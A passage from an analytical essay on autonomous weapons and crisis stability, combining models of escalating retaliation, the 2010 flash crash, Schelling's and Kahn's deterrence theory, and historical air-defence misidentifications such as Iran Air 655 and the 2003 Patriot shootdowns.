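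An adversary can make the measured rate irrelevant by creating the situations in which the weapon makes mistakes. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", the exploitation of a machine's predictable reactions. Leys's later article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), considers an opponent or third party that tricks a weapon into firing first. The opponent could then present itself as the victim, which might win it support abroad and justify its own use of force. A third party might want the two states to fight. Looser rules make such provocation easier because a less convincing imitation of a threat is enough to trigger an attack.

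### When each attack provokes another

The total harm also depends on how the other side responds. Suppose each attack provokes r further attacks on average. The first attack leads to r replies, these lead to r² more, and so on. When r is below 1, the expected total, including the first attack, is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 10 when r is 0.9. When r is 1 or more, the sum has no finite limit. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) uses the same mathematics for price changes that trigger other price changes.

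An exchange can end even when the average length is unlimited. At exactly r = 1, every chain eventually stops, but some are so long that the average has no limit. At r = 1.5, about 42 per cent of chains still die out if the number of replies to each attack varies at random according to a Poisson distribution. Several incidents on a border could therefore end without a war even if its rules were dangerously loose, and officials might wrongly conclude that the rules were safe.

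The expected number of attacks rises steeply as r approaches 1. Increasing r from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half an attack to the expected total, but increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 adds ten. When r is near 1, a planner who can estimate it only to within a tenth cannot reliably predict the scale of the conflict.

The posture switch affects both the number of first mistakes and the length of the chains of attacks that follow. Under the restrained rules, with one hostile vehicle in 1,000, the patrol makes 0.1 mistaken attacks. If r is 0.5, these lead to 0.2 attacks in total. Under the counter-attack rules, the patrol makes about ten mistaken attacks. If counter-attack rules on both sides also raise r to 0.9, the total is about 100, or 500 times as many. Governments would probably either stop the weapons or go to war long before the hundredth attack, so this figure is not a forecast. But a planner who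 considered only the false-alarm rate would miss the fivefold increase that comes from longer chains.

One side's restraint can limit the exchange even if the other side overreacts. Suppose the neighbour answers each attack with 1.5 attacks on average, while the patrol's side answers each with 0.5. Each full round then multiplies the number of attacks by 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the exchange shrinks. If the patrol's side raises its rate to 0.7, the product is 1.05 and the exchange grows. The same calculation applies to the two Amazon pricing programs.

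The model keeps r constant, although anger could raise it and alarm in the two capitals could lower it. It also ignores differences in size between attacks and the fact that ammunition would run out. It doesn't account for time either. Ten rounds of replies take ten days if ministers take a day to approve each one, but 20 seconds if machines return fire every two seconds.

### The stock market crash of 2010

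This model can be compared with a real event, the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, described it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

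High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a report in the derivatives trade press, reported that more than 27,000 changed hands between them in about 15 seconds. This raised trading volume, which makes a program that sells a fixed share of volume sell faster. Prices fell steeply, and by 2:45 outstanding buy orders had shrunk to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning.

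Filimonov and Sornette tried to measure the chain reaction with a model in which each price change makes others more likely. They estimated how many further price changes each one directly triggers on average, which is the market's equivalent of r. During the crash, this estimate rose from about 0.72 to 0.95. In the formula above, that raises the expected total from each outside event from about 3.6 price changes to 20. The estimate hardly changed on 27 April 2010, when news of a cut in Greece's credit rating caused a similar fall. This difference supports the idea that machines reacting to one another made the May crash worse.

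Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. This is compatible with a feedback loop, since programs with fixed rules can form one, but it counts against the idea that the machines suddenly panicked. Scharre notes that researchers dispute the regulators' explanation and that US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. If the charge was right, the crash may also have involved someone deliberately exploiting other traders' algorithms.

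Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, studied much shorter jumps, in which a share price moved by more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds. Among 100 heavily traded US shares, they counted 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. They attribute the jumps mainly to moments when few orders are waiting and even a modest trade can move the price a long way, though they do not rule out other causes. Most of these events therefore resemble a single trade moving a thin market more than machines reacting to each other, so their frequency is only weak evidence that rival machines routinely provoke each other.

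The trading halt is the most encouraging part of the episode. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trades in the futures for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credited the pause with letting buyers return, and prices soon began to recover. The fund's selling program continued until 2:51, so the pause seems to have interrupted the chain reaction without removing its original cause.

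A pause of a few seconds between autonomous weapons might likewise prevent some counter-attacks, but it would give people little time to establish what had happened. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought a five-second pause had worked well on the day of the crash but might be too short after major news. A minister who has just heard of gunfire on the border would need far longer. Both governments would also have to agree to the pause, because no one could impose it on them as an exchange can on traders.

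The killing of a farmer also can't be reversed, whereas *When Finance Meets Physics* (2014) reports that more than 20,000 "clearly erroneous" trades were cancelled after the crash. In markets, lower prices attract buyers, which counteracts a fall. A border clash has no equally dependable restraint, although fear of war may persuade leaders to hold back.

In one respect, fighting at the border is easier to calm than the market crash was. Several trading firms withdrew during the crash because they doubted their data, which left fewer buyers to support prices. But when a weapon stops firing because its data look doubtful, the other side's machines have no fire to respond to. One government can arrange this without the other's consent, and based on r, its restraint may be enough to end the exchange. But it must accept the risk that the attack is real, which is hardest when it believes that whoever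 strikes first will win.

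## How crisis stability theory treats automated retaliation

The belief that whoever strikes first will win can start a war that neither side wants. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND Corporation paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both want the burglar to leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may suspect that the burglar thinks so, which gives each a reason to fire first.

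Machines that are certain to retaliate make a first strike less attractive, but they may also fire by mistake, which gives the other side more reason to strike before they do. Both governments in a crisis can face these conflicting incentives.

### A game of striking or holding

Suppose two states must each decide whether to strike or hold without knowing what the other will do. The invented figures below show one state's losses in each case, and the other state's losses mirror them.

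| | The other state holds | The other state strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −10 |
| Strike | −4 | −8 |

Peace is the best outcome for both states, since an attacker loses 4 even if its surprise attack succeeds. So a state that is sure the other will hold will hold too. If it is sure the other will strike, it will also strike, because losing 8 is better than losing 10.

In between, the choice depends on p, the probability that the other side strikes. Holding costs 10p on average. Striking costs 8p + 4(1 − p), which comes to 4 + 4p. Striking is the cheaper choice when

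10p > 4 + 4p, or p > 2/3

With these figures, striking first makes sense only if a government is fairly sure it will be attacked. If both states acquire fast autonomous weapons that can destroy much of an opponent's force before anyone can respond, the loss from being struck first might rise to 16. Striking first then makes sense when 16p > 4 + 4p, so the threshold falls to 1/3, half its earlier value. Each government now has reason to attack on weaker suspicion, although neither has become more aggressive.

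Guaranteed retaliation has the opposite effect. If the other state's machines always return fire, a state that strikes first loses 8. With the loss from being struck first back at 10, striking is better than waiting only when 10p > 8, so the threshold for p rises to 0.8.

Weapons bought for retaliation may also serve for attack, because a drone that can retaliate within seconds can usually also attack within seconds. If a state loses 16 when it is struck first and always loses 8 when it strikes, the threshold is 1/2, lower than the original 2/3. A state that bought fast weapons purely for retaliation could therefore leave its rival more ready to strike than before.

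False triggers complicate this further because they raise p. Suppose a government sees a 10 per cent chance that its rival will attack deliberately, and a further 10 per cent chance that the rival's retaliation system will fire by mistake during the crisis. Then p is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, which is still far below the threshold of 0.8. The system has moved the government slightly further from attacking, because the gap between p and the threshold has grown from 0.57 to 0.61. The gap would be smaller than it was without the system only if the chance of a false trigger exceeded about 15 per cent.

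The threshold measures only the incentive for a deliberate attack, so it does not by itself justify automated retaliation. In one crisis out of ten, this system would start the fighting while both governments were holding back. If the rival would otherwise have attacked deliberately in one crisis out of fifty, the system prevents at most a 2 per cent risk of war and adds a 10 per cent risk.

### When fear lowers the standard of proof

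Schelling asked whether fear could feed on itself until two rational governments went to war. In his game, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking without good reason, perhaps because somebody sends off the attacking force by mistake. When that chance is the same for both sides, they switch abruptly from holding to attacking as it passes 50 per cent.

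Below that limit, each player can see that the other has too little reason to attack, so considering the other's fears gives neither player more reason to attack. Mutual fear therefore does not gradually lead rational players who know the odds into war.

Nervous players might attack, and so might rational ones who rely on an imperfect warning system. Such a system can mistake a seagull for an attacking aircraft or an aircraft for a seagull, and as with the patrol's firing rules, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to attack its rival by mistake. The rival then has good reason to accept weaker evidence too. The border commander who moves the patrol to the counter-attack rules is lowering the standard of evidence in the same way, even though nobody has decided to attack.

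Suppose each side has a 2 per cent risk of launching a mistaken attack in calm conditions, and in a crisis adds half the risk it sees on the other side. Both risks settle at 4 per cent. If each side adds nine-tenths of the other's risk, they settle at 20 per cent. If each adds all of it, the risks never settle. The same arithmetic applies to chains of counter-attacks, but here the risk grows before anyone has fired.

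Schelling compares the two sides to armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building, each tempted to shoot at any figure in case it is a burglar. Both would be safer if both were slower to shoot. In his model, two states that are equally likely to attack deliberately and must have identical warning systems do best with no warning system at all, unless a surprise victory is worth more than peace. In that case, they need some warning to make surprise less likely.

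An agreement between two states not to fire too readily is difficult to enforce because neither can check how readily the other will fire. Inspectors might count radars, but the risk also depends on how long an officer will wait to be sure of an attack before firing. One state may therefore not find out that the other has broken the agreement until war starts.

### Threats that bind the threatener

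Retaliation usually hurts the side that carries it out as well as its target. Once an attack has happened, the threat of retaliation has failed to deter it, and the victim may prefer to end the fighting. An aggressor who expects this has less to fear. In the game, the threshold rises to 0.8 only if the attacker believes that retaliation is certain.

Schelling argued that a government should normally threaten that it *will* act, and should make itself unable to back out. US troops in Cold War Europe were a "trip wire" of this kind, meant to convince Moscow that a war in Europe would involve the United States whether or not Washington wanted to fight.

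A machine can make the commitment firmer because nobody is left to change their mind. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme version in 1960, in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). He imagined a state spending, say, $10 billion on a device that could destroy all human life. The state would bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded on US territory, the computer would set off the device. Apart from the risk of coding errors, this seems ideal for deterring a direct attack. The same logic applies on a smaller scale to Leys's weapons in Korea, which cut off contact with their own commanders.

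Kahn then adapted the machine to deter lesser provocations. In this version, the computer is "well-informed" about world affairs, and its owner publishes a criminal code for the Soviet Union. The machine destroys the world if the Soviets violate any part of the code. Like the broad kind of trigger on the border, this version depends on a machine's judgement of political events. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own code. The two codes would conflict immediately, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build such a machine.

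Kahn described the doomsday machine in order to reject it. According to a paper from the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first four, but Kahn considered it far too hard to control, because if deterrence failed it would kill too many people and nobody could intervene. He thought most leaders would sooner accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even accommodate an adversary to the point of surrender, than buy one.

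A gun on a border road can kill only a few people by mistake, so the part of Kahn's objection about accidental deaths is much weaker for the patrol. The gun is also a weaker threat, because no general will cancel an invasion for fear of one machine gun. If it deters an invasion at all, it does so because the shooting might escalate.

### Leaving war to chance

Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" relies on the risk of unintended escalation. Few people would believe a government that threatened all-out war over a border post, but they might well believe that a clash there could get out of hand even if both governments tried to stop it. Schelling defined brinkmanship as deliberately creating a risk that the threatener does not fully control.

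Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel. Each daily spin has a small, known chance of starting total war, and nobody can stop the wheel until the other side gives in. The owner does not have to persuade anyone that they would choose war. Schelling suggested in a footnote that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the box is. An opponent who knows that the owner cannot switch it off has nothing to gain by waiting for the owner to back down.

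The chance of war has to be small because the danger begins at once. A 1 per cent risk each week comes to just under 10 per cent over ten weeks. At 20 per cent a week, it would reach 89 per cent, and war would probably start before the other government could organise a withdrawal.

An autonomous weapon might have a similar effect. Michael Haas of ETH Zurich concedes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in The National Interest, that the fear of losing control could make both sides behave more responsibly. Schelling pointed out that a state can also create this kind of risk unintentionally, as a by-product of ordinary precautions in a crisis.

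However, the border patrol differs from Schelling's black box in two ways. The opponent knows the box's odds, but nobody knows how often the patrol will make mistakes in a crisis unlike any it has operated in. The opponent can also stop the box by complying, whereas a lost farmer can set off the patrol however carefully the neighbouring government behaves. Because the neighbour cannot reduce that risk, the risk gives it no reason for restraint.

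A government that provokes a crisis without starting a war may also conclude, with little reason, that the next attempt will be safer. Schelling compares such a government to someone who has survived one round of Russian roulette.

### What an automated threat needs in order to deter

An automated threat cannot deter an opponent who does not know about it. In a book excerpt published by WTTW, the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg recalls an example from the 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. The Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and a bomb from a single US aircraft, sent by a rogue commander, sets it off.

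Publicising the rule also has drawbacks. If the border state announces that the patrol will fire on anything that comes within 600 metres, the neighbour learns that it can safely park a scout car at 650, and someone who wants to provoke a war learns exactly what behaviour to imitate. A government can avoid this by keeping the rule vague, but then the neighbour may cross the line without knowing where it is.

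To deter attacks, an autonomous weapon must also respond to real attacks and to little else. Deterrence depends on a state faring worse if it attacks than if it holds back. If an autonomous patrol keeps firing on a neighbouring state's harmless vehicles, that state suffers either way and gains less from holding back.

The threat must also come with a credible promise not to strike if the other side complies. In one of Schelling's games, a player gets 1 by defying a threat and taking the punishment, but 0 by complying, because the threatener would then take advantage of them. The threat fails even though the punishment is certain. If the threatener also promises not to take advantage, complying is worth 4 and the threat works.

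Automation is better suited to threatening retaliation than to promising not to attack first. A state can have an autonomous patrol programmed to return fire every time, which commits the state to that response. It can also have the patrol programmed never to fire first, but the artillery behind the patrol could still do so, and programmers could change the program overnight. An automated threat may therefore convince a neighbour that it would suffer losses if it attacked, but leave it unsure whether it would be safe if it held back.

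### How fast and cheap weapons change the incentives

Altmann and Sauer describe two swarms that could start a war by mistake, but they also argue that autonomous weapons strengthen the case for attacking on purpose. An attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers, the weapons can be cheap enough to throw away, and a swarm is hard to stop because it can come from many directions at once. Small drones could carry only a few hundred grams each, but that is enough to kill a political leader or damage an antenna. Their argument rests on the combination of these factors, and they do not think cheapness alone makes a state more likely to use a weapon.

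In the game, if an attacker's loss from striking a state that holds falls from 4 to 2, the threshold drops from 2/3 to 1/2. But replacing troops with machines can also reduce the victim's losses. If both sides do so and every loss in the table is halved, the threshold stays at 2/3 and a war does half as much damage. Fewer casualties are therefore destabilising mainly when attackers benefit more than defenders. Swarms that overwhelm defences would have that effect, and better defences against drones would reduce it.

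Burgess Laird, a researcher at RAND, argues in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020) that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed may expect to lose much of its force in the opening attack. It is then under pressure to strike before it is too weak to do so. The game's fall from 2/3 to 1/3 represents this pressure. Once fighting begins, the same fear of losing quickly could lead a government to escalate, perhaps even to nuclear weapons.

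Speed is a separate problem for leaders who want to stop the fighting. Diplomats need time to exchange messages and find a way to de-escalate, and Laird expects machines to act faster than political leaders can decide. Commanders normally try to move faster than an enemy can respond, but Laird thinks this is much riskier against a nuclear-armed opponent, whose leaders need time to see that a clash is still limited.

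Laird also worries about attacks on equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces. In a scenario set around 2030, Russia has invaded the Baltic states, and NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad to help drive Russian forces out of the Baltics. NATO regards the strikes as a normal part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow could see them as the start of an attempt to disable Russia's nuclear forces, which depend on some of the same networks. Russian leaders might then feel pressure to use nuclear weapons while they still could.

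Laird disagrees with Altmann and Sauer on this point. Altmann and Sauer say the escalation mechanisms they describe would not operate against an adversary without autonomous weapons. Laird expects Russia to prioritize nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles over matching US autonomous weapons, and sees the danger in that imbalance. Both views can be right, because they concern different cases. Autonomous weapons can trigger attacks from each other only if both sides have them, but a government without any can still fear for its nuclear forces. Both dangers would be much smaller against a state with neither autonomous nor nuclear weapons.

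Laird's remaining concern is that machines will misread each other's restraint. If one side slowed its attacks to invite talks, the other side's weapons might advance because they were programmed to exploit every opening. They might also mistake a show of resolve for preparation to attack. The risk depends heavily on the weapons' rules. A patrol programmed to fire only when fired upon would not exploit a lull, but one programmed to regain lost ground might.

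### Why governments might leave a person in charge

The political scientist Michael Horowitz accepts much of this argument but doubts that governments will automate as readily as it assumes. In a talk summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, their greater speed and the loss of human control over battlefield choices. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn that both the need to fight at machine speed and excessive trust in machines could cause unintended escalation. They also argue that automation in nuclear operations, if used well, could prevent accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis.

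The danger of automating retaliation may depend on how confident a state is in its second-strike forces, the nuclear weapons that would survive an attack and could be used to retaliate (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). A government that trusts these forces can wait for better information, but one that expects to lose them may be tempted to let machines launch them before they are destroyed. Horowitz suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted than the United States.

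The game shows why forces that can survive an attack matter. Suppose a side that is struck first loses only 8, the same as when both sides strike. Striking first would be the better choice only if 8p > 4 + 4p, which would require p to be greater than 1, so no amount of suspicion could justify it. In this game, survivable forces therefore improve stability more than automated retaliation does, without adding false triggers. In the magazine article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling similarly asked for forces that need not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory".

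Autonomous systems could also undermine that confidence. Drones might track mobile missile launchers, and networks of sensors might follow submarines through narrow waters. Horowitz doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical any time soon. A launcher can move after a drone finds it and before a missile arrives, and underwater sensors have limited power and poor communications. But a government that fears a disarming strike may act on that fear even if its rival can't carry one out.

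Horowitz also expects leaders to resist systems that tie their hands in a war. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them because they know that algorithms can fail. This is a fair objection to scenarios in which officials casually give up the power to approve retaliation. It is less reassuring about lower-stakes weapons, because a president who would never let a computer launch a nuclear missile may not know which firing rules a patrol vehicle is using. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional weapons.

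People may also trust a system more or less than its quality warrants. Horowitz argues that enthusiasm for a new technology can lead users to trust it too much. After disappointments, they may trust it too little even as it improves, and so disregard a correct warning that an alarm is false. With experience, their expectations come closer to its real performance. The most dangerous time is when a system seems good enough to deploy but still has serious faults. Horowitz acknowledges having too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about how AI will affect nuclear stability, so these are predictions about how organisations will behave.

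### Why fear of attack rarely starts a war

The advantage of striking first also rarely outweighs the costs of war, according to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, which defines a war as pre-emptive when it does.

In an invented example, two states of equal strength dispute land worth 100 to each. A war would cost each state 15 and give each an even chance of winning all the land, so war is worth 50 − 15, or 35, to either side. Any division that gives each state between 35 and 65 is therefore at least as good for both as fighting.

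If striking first raises a state's chance of winning to 60 per cent, a surprise attack is worth 45. Each side then demands at least 45, so the range of acceptable deals shrinks to between 45 and 55. At 65 per cent, only an equal split satisfies both sides, and above that no deal does.

First-strike advantages can therefore do harm long before they are large enough to cause a pre-emptive war, because they narrow the range of settlements both sides would accept. Autonomous weapons could narrow that range both by raising the chance of winning by surprise and by lowering the cost of war. If they raise the chance to 60 per cent and cut the cost from 15 to 10, only the equal split is left.

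Pre-emptive wars are rare, which counts against any prediction that fast weapons will regularly make governments attack out of fear. Their rarity is much weaker evidence about mistaken attacks, because it partly reflects leaders' decisions to wait, which they have usually had strong reasons and often enough time to do. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a farmer's truck as an attack can start the fighting without anyone deciding that war is worthwhile, even when both governments still see a deal they would prefer.

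*Algorithmic Stability*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that claims about AI causing escalation had been explored through literature reviews, alternative scenarios and illustrative games, but not tested. It also says that better information can reduce uncertainty and so support deterrence. The criticism about testing applies equally to arguments that automated retaliation would keep the peace, since those also come mostly from theory. Researchers have since presented people with scenarios involving automated threats in surveys.

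### Warnings that the other side cannot see

A government may loosen a weapon's rules to send a warning. The warning works only if the other side notices the change and understands it. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomous and remotely controlled weapons can look identical from the outside, since the difference may be only a software setting. Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could change it back within minutes of their leaving.

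A neighbouring state sees the same patrol vehicle before and after the switch to weapons free. If the government announces the change, the neighbour has to decide whether to believe it. If the government says nothing, the neighbour may learn of the new rules when the patrol opens fire. Showing that the patrol has returned to its restrained rules is just as difficult, because it still has the same gun.

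Sacks illustrates these problems with the example of a naval blockade. A defender sets uncrewed ships to attack any foreign vessel that comes within a set distance, and tries to warn an opponent whose crewed ships are approaching. The outcome depends on whether the weapons behave predictably and whether the warning gets through.

| | The opponent understands the warning | The opponent does not |
|---|---|---|
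| **The weapons behave predictably** | Tripwire: both sides know where the line is and what follows | One-sided uncertainty: the opponent may doubt a real threat |
| **The weapons do not** | Bluff: the opponent expects an attack that may not come | Brinkmanship: neither side knows what will happen |

Sacks considers the tripwire the most stable because it leaves the two sides with the fewest secrets from each other. Yet the opponent's captain cannot tell a tripwire from a successful bluff without sailing across the line. The tripwire also relies on the assumption that only a deliberate challenge would bring a ship that close. A ship could instead lose its engines and drift towards the blockade, and it would be in the most danger if the weapons worked as promised.

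An opponent that receives the warning may still misunderstand its purpose. Sacks draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that a state can make itself safer without threatening others if its defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. The patrol's gun could protect the border post or cover troops advancing past it. Secrecy makes these two uses harder to tell apart, and governments have good reasons to keep the details of autonomous weapons secret. Jervis considered a situation doubly dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can distinguish attack from defence.

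A defensive switch can look even more threatening when weapons must be activated before an enemy can destroy them. Haas suggests that autonomous weapons may be much easier to destroy before they start operating by themselves, which gives their owner a reason to activate them early. A rival that sees or suspects this then has a reason to activate its own. Haas attributes the pressure to strike to the possibility that activation will make the weapons far more capable, and does not think that autonomous weapons kept on alert at their bases create more pressure than similar weapons under human control.

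If autonomous weapons are already patrolling, the rival has to consider what they might do as well as what their owner intends. The rival may also be more willing to shoot at them because nobody is on board. A commander who destroys one to show resolve could trigger a counter-attack from the rest.

The experienced national security officials and experts in CSIS's crisis games saw a similar danger in surveillance. They wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft but worried that the rival's automated warning system could not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. A more optimistic argument in the discussion was that, because wars are rare, a system trained on past events should treat extra flights as routine and war as unlikely. That is plausible for software that estimates probabilities from a long record, but a patrol with a fixed rule to fire on anything within 600 metres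 makes no such estimate.

Because firing rules are hard to observe, Schelling recommended changing things the other side can see. A state could visibly reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or pay to improve its rival's warning system so that the rival makes fewer mistakes. Schelling warned that some improvements could backfire by encouraging governments to set their alarms more sensitively. On the border, the simplest visible step would be to move the patrol back until its gun no longer reached the other side. The neighbour could confirm this with binoculars, though the post would have less protection if an attack came.

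## The record of air defences that fired on the wrong aircraft

Like the border officer, air-defence crews have often faced an unknown contact that keeps approaching and does not answer. Some fired on the wrong aircraft, and official inquiries later reconstructed what they saw and decided, in one case almost second by second. These inquiries are the best evidence of how a readier posture leads to mistaken attacks, although a person made the final decision in most cases.

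### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was operating under rules of engagement that the US government had revised after an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, killing 37 sailors. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the revised rules emphasised that commanders in the Persian Gulf did not have to be shot at before responding.

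By July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport for both military and civilian aircraft. US ships had challenged no F-14s in the first half of June but seven in the next two weeks. Intelligence reports warned of an operation against US forces over the 4 July holiday. On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter, and at 10:13 local time Vincennes opened fire on the boats. ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), from an archive of US diplomatic history, places the ship in Iranian territorial waters, although its crew said in radio warnings that it was in international waters.

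Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a course towards the ship. Aegis, the cruiser's combat system, tracked it from the start. As it crossed the coast, an operator labelled it as unknown and assumed to be an enemy. Then the ship's identification equipment picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator had left the equipment pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had moved away, so the code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending the correct civilian code throughout, but much of the control room now believed an F-14 was approaching.

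Officers then told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. The Aegis recordings show that it climbed steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress unconsciously make the evidence fit what they expect. The inquiry also considered the simpler explanation that an operator had read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and others had mistaken it for altitude.

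In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) describes a third possibility. Aegis may have given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would then have seen a real descent by a different aircraft. The official timeline offers some support for this. It records an operator calling up the old number and getting a contact 110 nautical miles away.

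About seven minutes passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly four of those minutes, and spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. The regional naval commander had agreed that Vincennes could fire on the supposed F-14 at 20 nautical miles if the ship had warned it and it had not turned away. Rogers held fire at that distance because the ship had detected no fighter radar, then turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away.

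The crew broadcast repeated warnings on military and civilian distress frequencies. Some were addressed to an "Iranian F-14", and the inquiry concluded that they did not make clear which aircraft the ship meant. The airliner's pilot was busy with take-off and two sets of air traffic controllers, and was probably not listening to the distress channel. The border patrol's software also counts unanswered hails as evidence against a vehicle, whether or not the driver has heard them.

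The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same airliner, and its captain did not consider the aircraft a threat. He saw that it would not pass close to Sides, had detected no radar signals from it and thought F-14s poorly suited to attacking ships. Two of the crew identified it as an airliner, which shows that correct identification was possible in the time available. They recalled telling the officer in charge of weapons, who did not remember hearing them. The comparison is not a fair test of the two crews, because Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

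Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. This is a serious argument for automation, since software reading the altitude directly would have registered that the aircraft was climbing. But Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that the mistaken F-14 label had made little difference, because without it the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way.

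If Crowe was right, a machine with perfect data could have made the same mistake under the same rule. The aircraft had left a military airfield, was approaching the ship and had ignored its warnings. A programmer could have programmed it to spare any aircraft sending a civilian code, but crews had seen Iranian military aircraft use those codes too. A machine programmed to fire at 20 miles would also have fired sooner than Rogers did.

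Fogarty attributed the shooting mainly to stress, lack of time and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly near a battle. He judged that Rogers had acted prudently. He recommended better displays but no change to the rules of engagement.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

In 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. In both cases the software had mistaken an aircraft for a missile. The crews were expecting Iraqi ballistic missiles, possibly with chemical warheads. The Defense Science Board (2005) reported that Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, but had no assigned role against aircraft.

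That exception led to the first deaths. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The Tornado's IFF equipment, which should have identified it as friendly, had failed, probably for lack of power, although FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the equipment had seemed to the Tornado's crew to be working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

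The battery was in "autonomous" mode, which meant it was working without contact with headquarters, not that it chose targets and fired by itself. FlightGlobal also reported that vital parts of its communications system were still on their way to the Gulf and that its operators were newly trained. Without those parts, the operators had no second radar picture to compare with their own.

The British inquiry found several contributing causes, including the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile, the rules of engagement, crew training and the failed IFF equipment (Aviation Safety Network, *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403*). Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules (Caplin 2004). US investigators also concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules,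 and found no negligence (DVIDS, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). If the crew killed two allies while following the rules, preventing the deaths would have required changing the criteria rather than improving discipline.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Of these cases, this one most resembles the exchange of fire between two border patrols, because a weapon's automated behaviour provoked a counter-attack, even though both sides belonged to the same military.

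In early April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding explains that several Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce "ghost tracks", false trajectories that looked like those of ballistic missiles. Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The battery fired once they were ready because it was in automatic mode.

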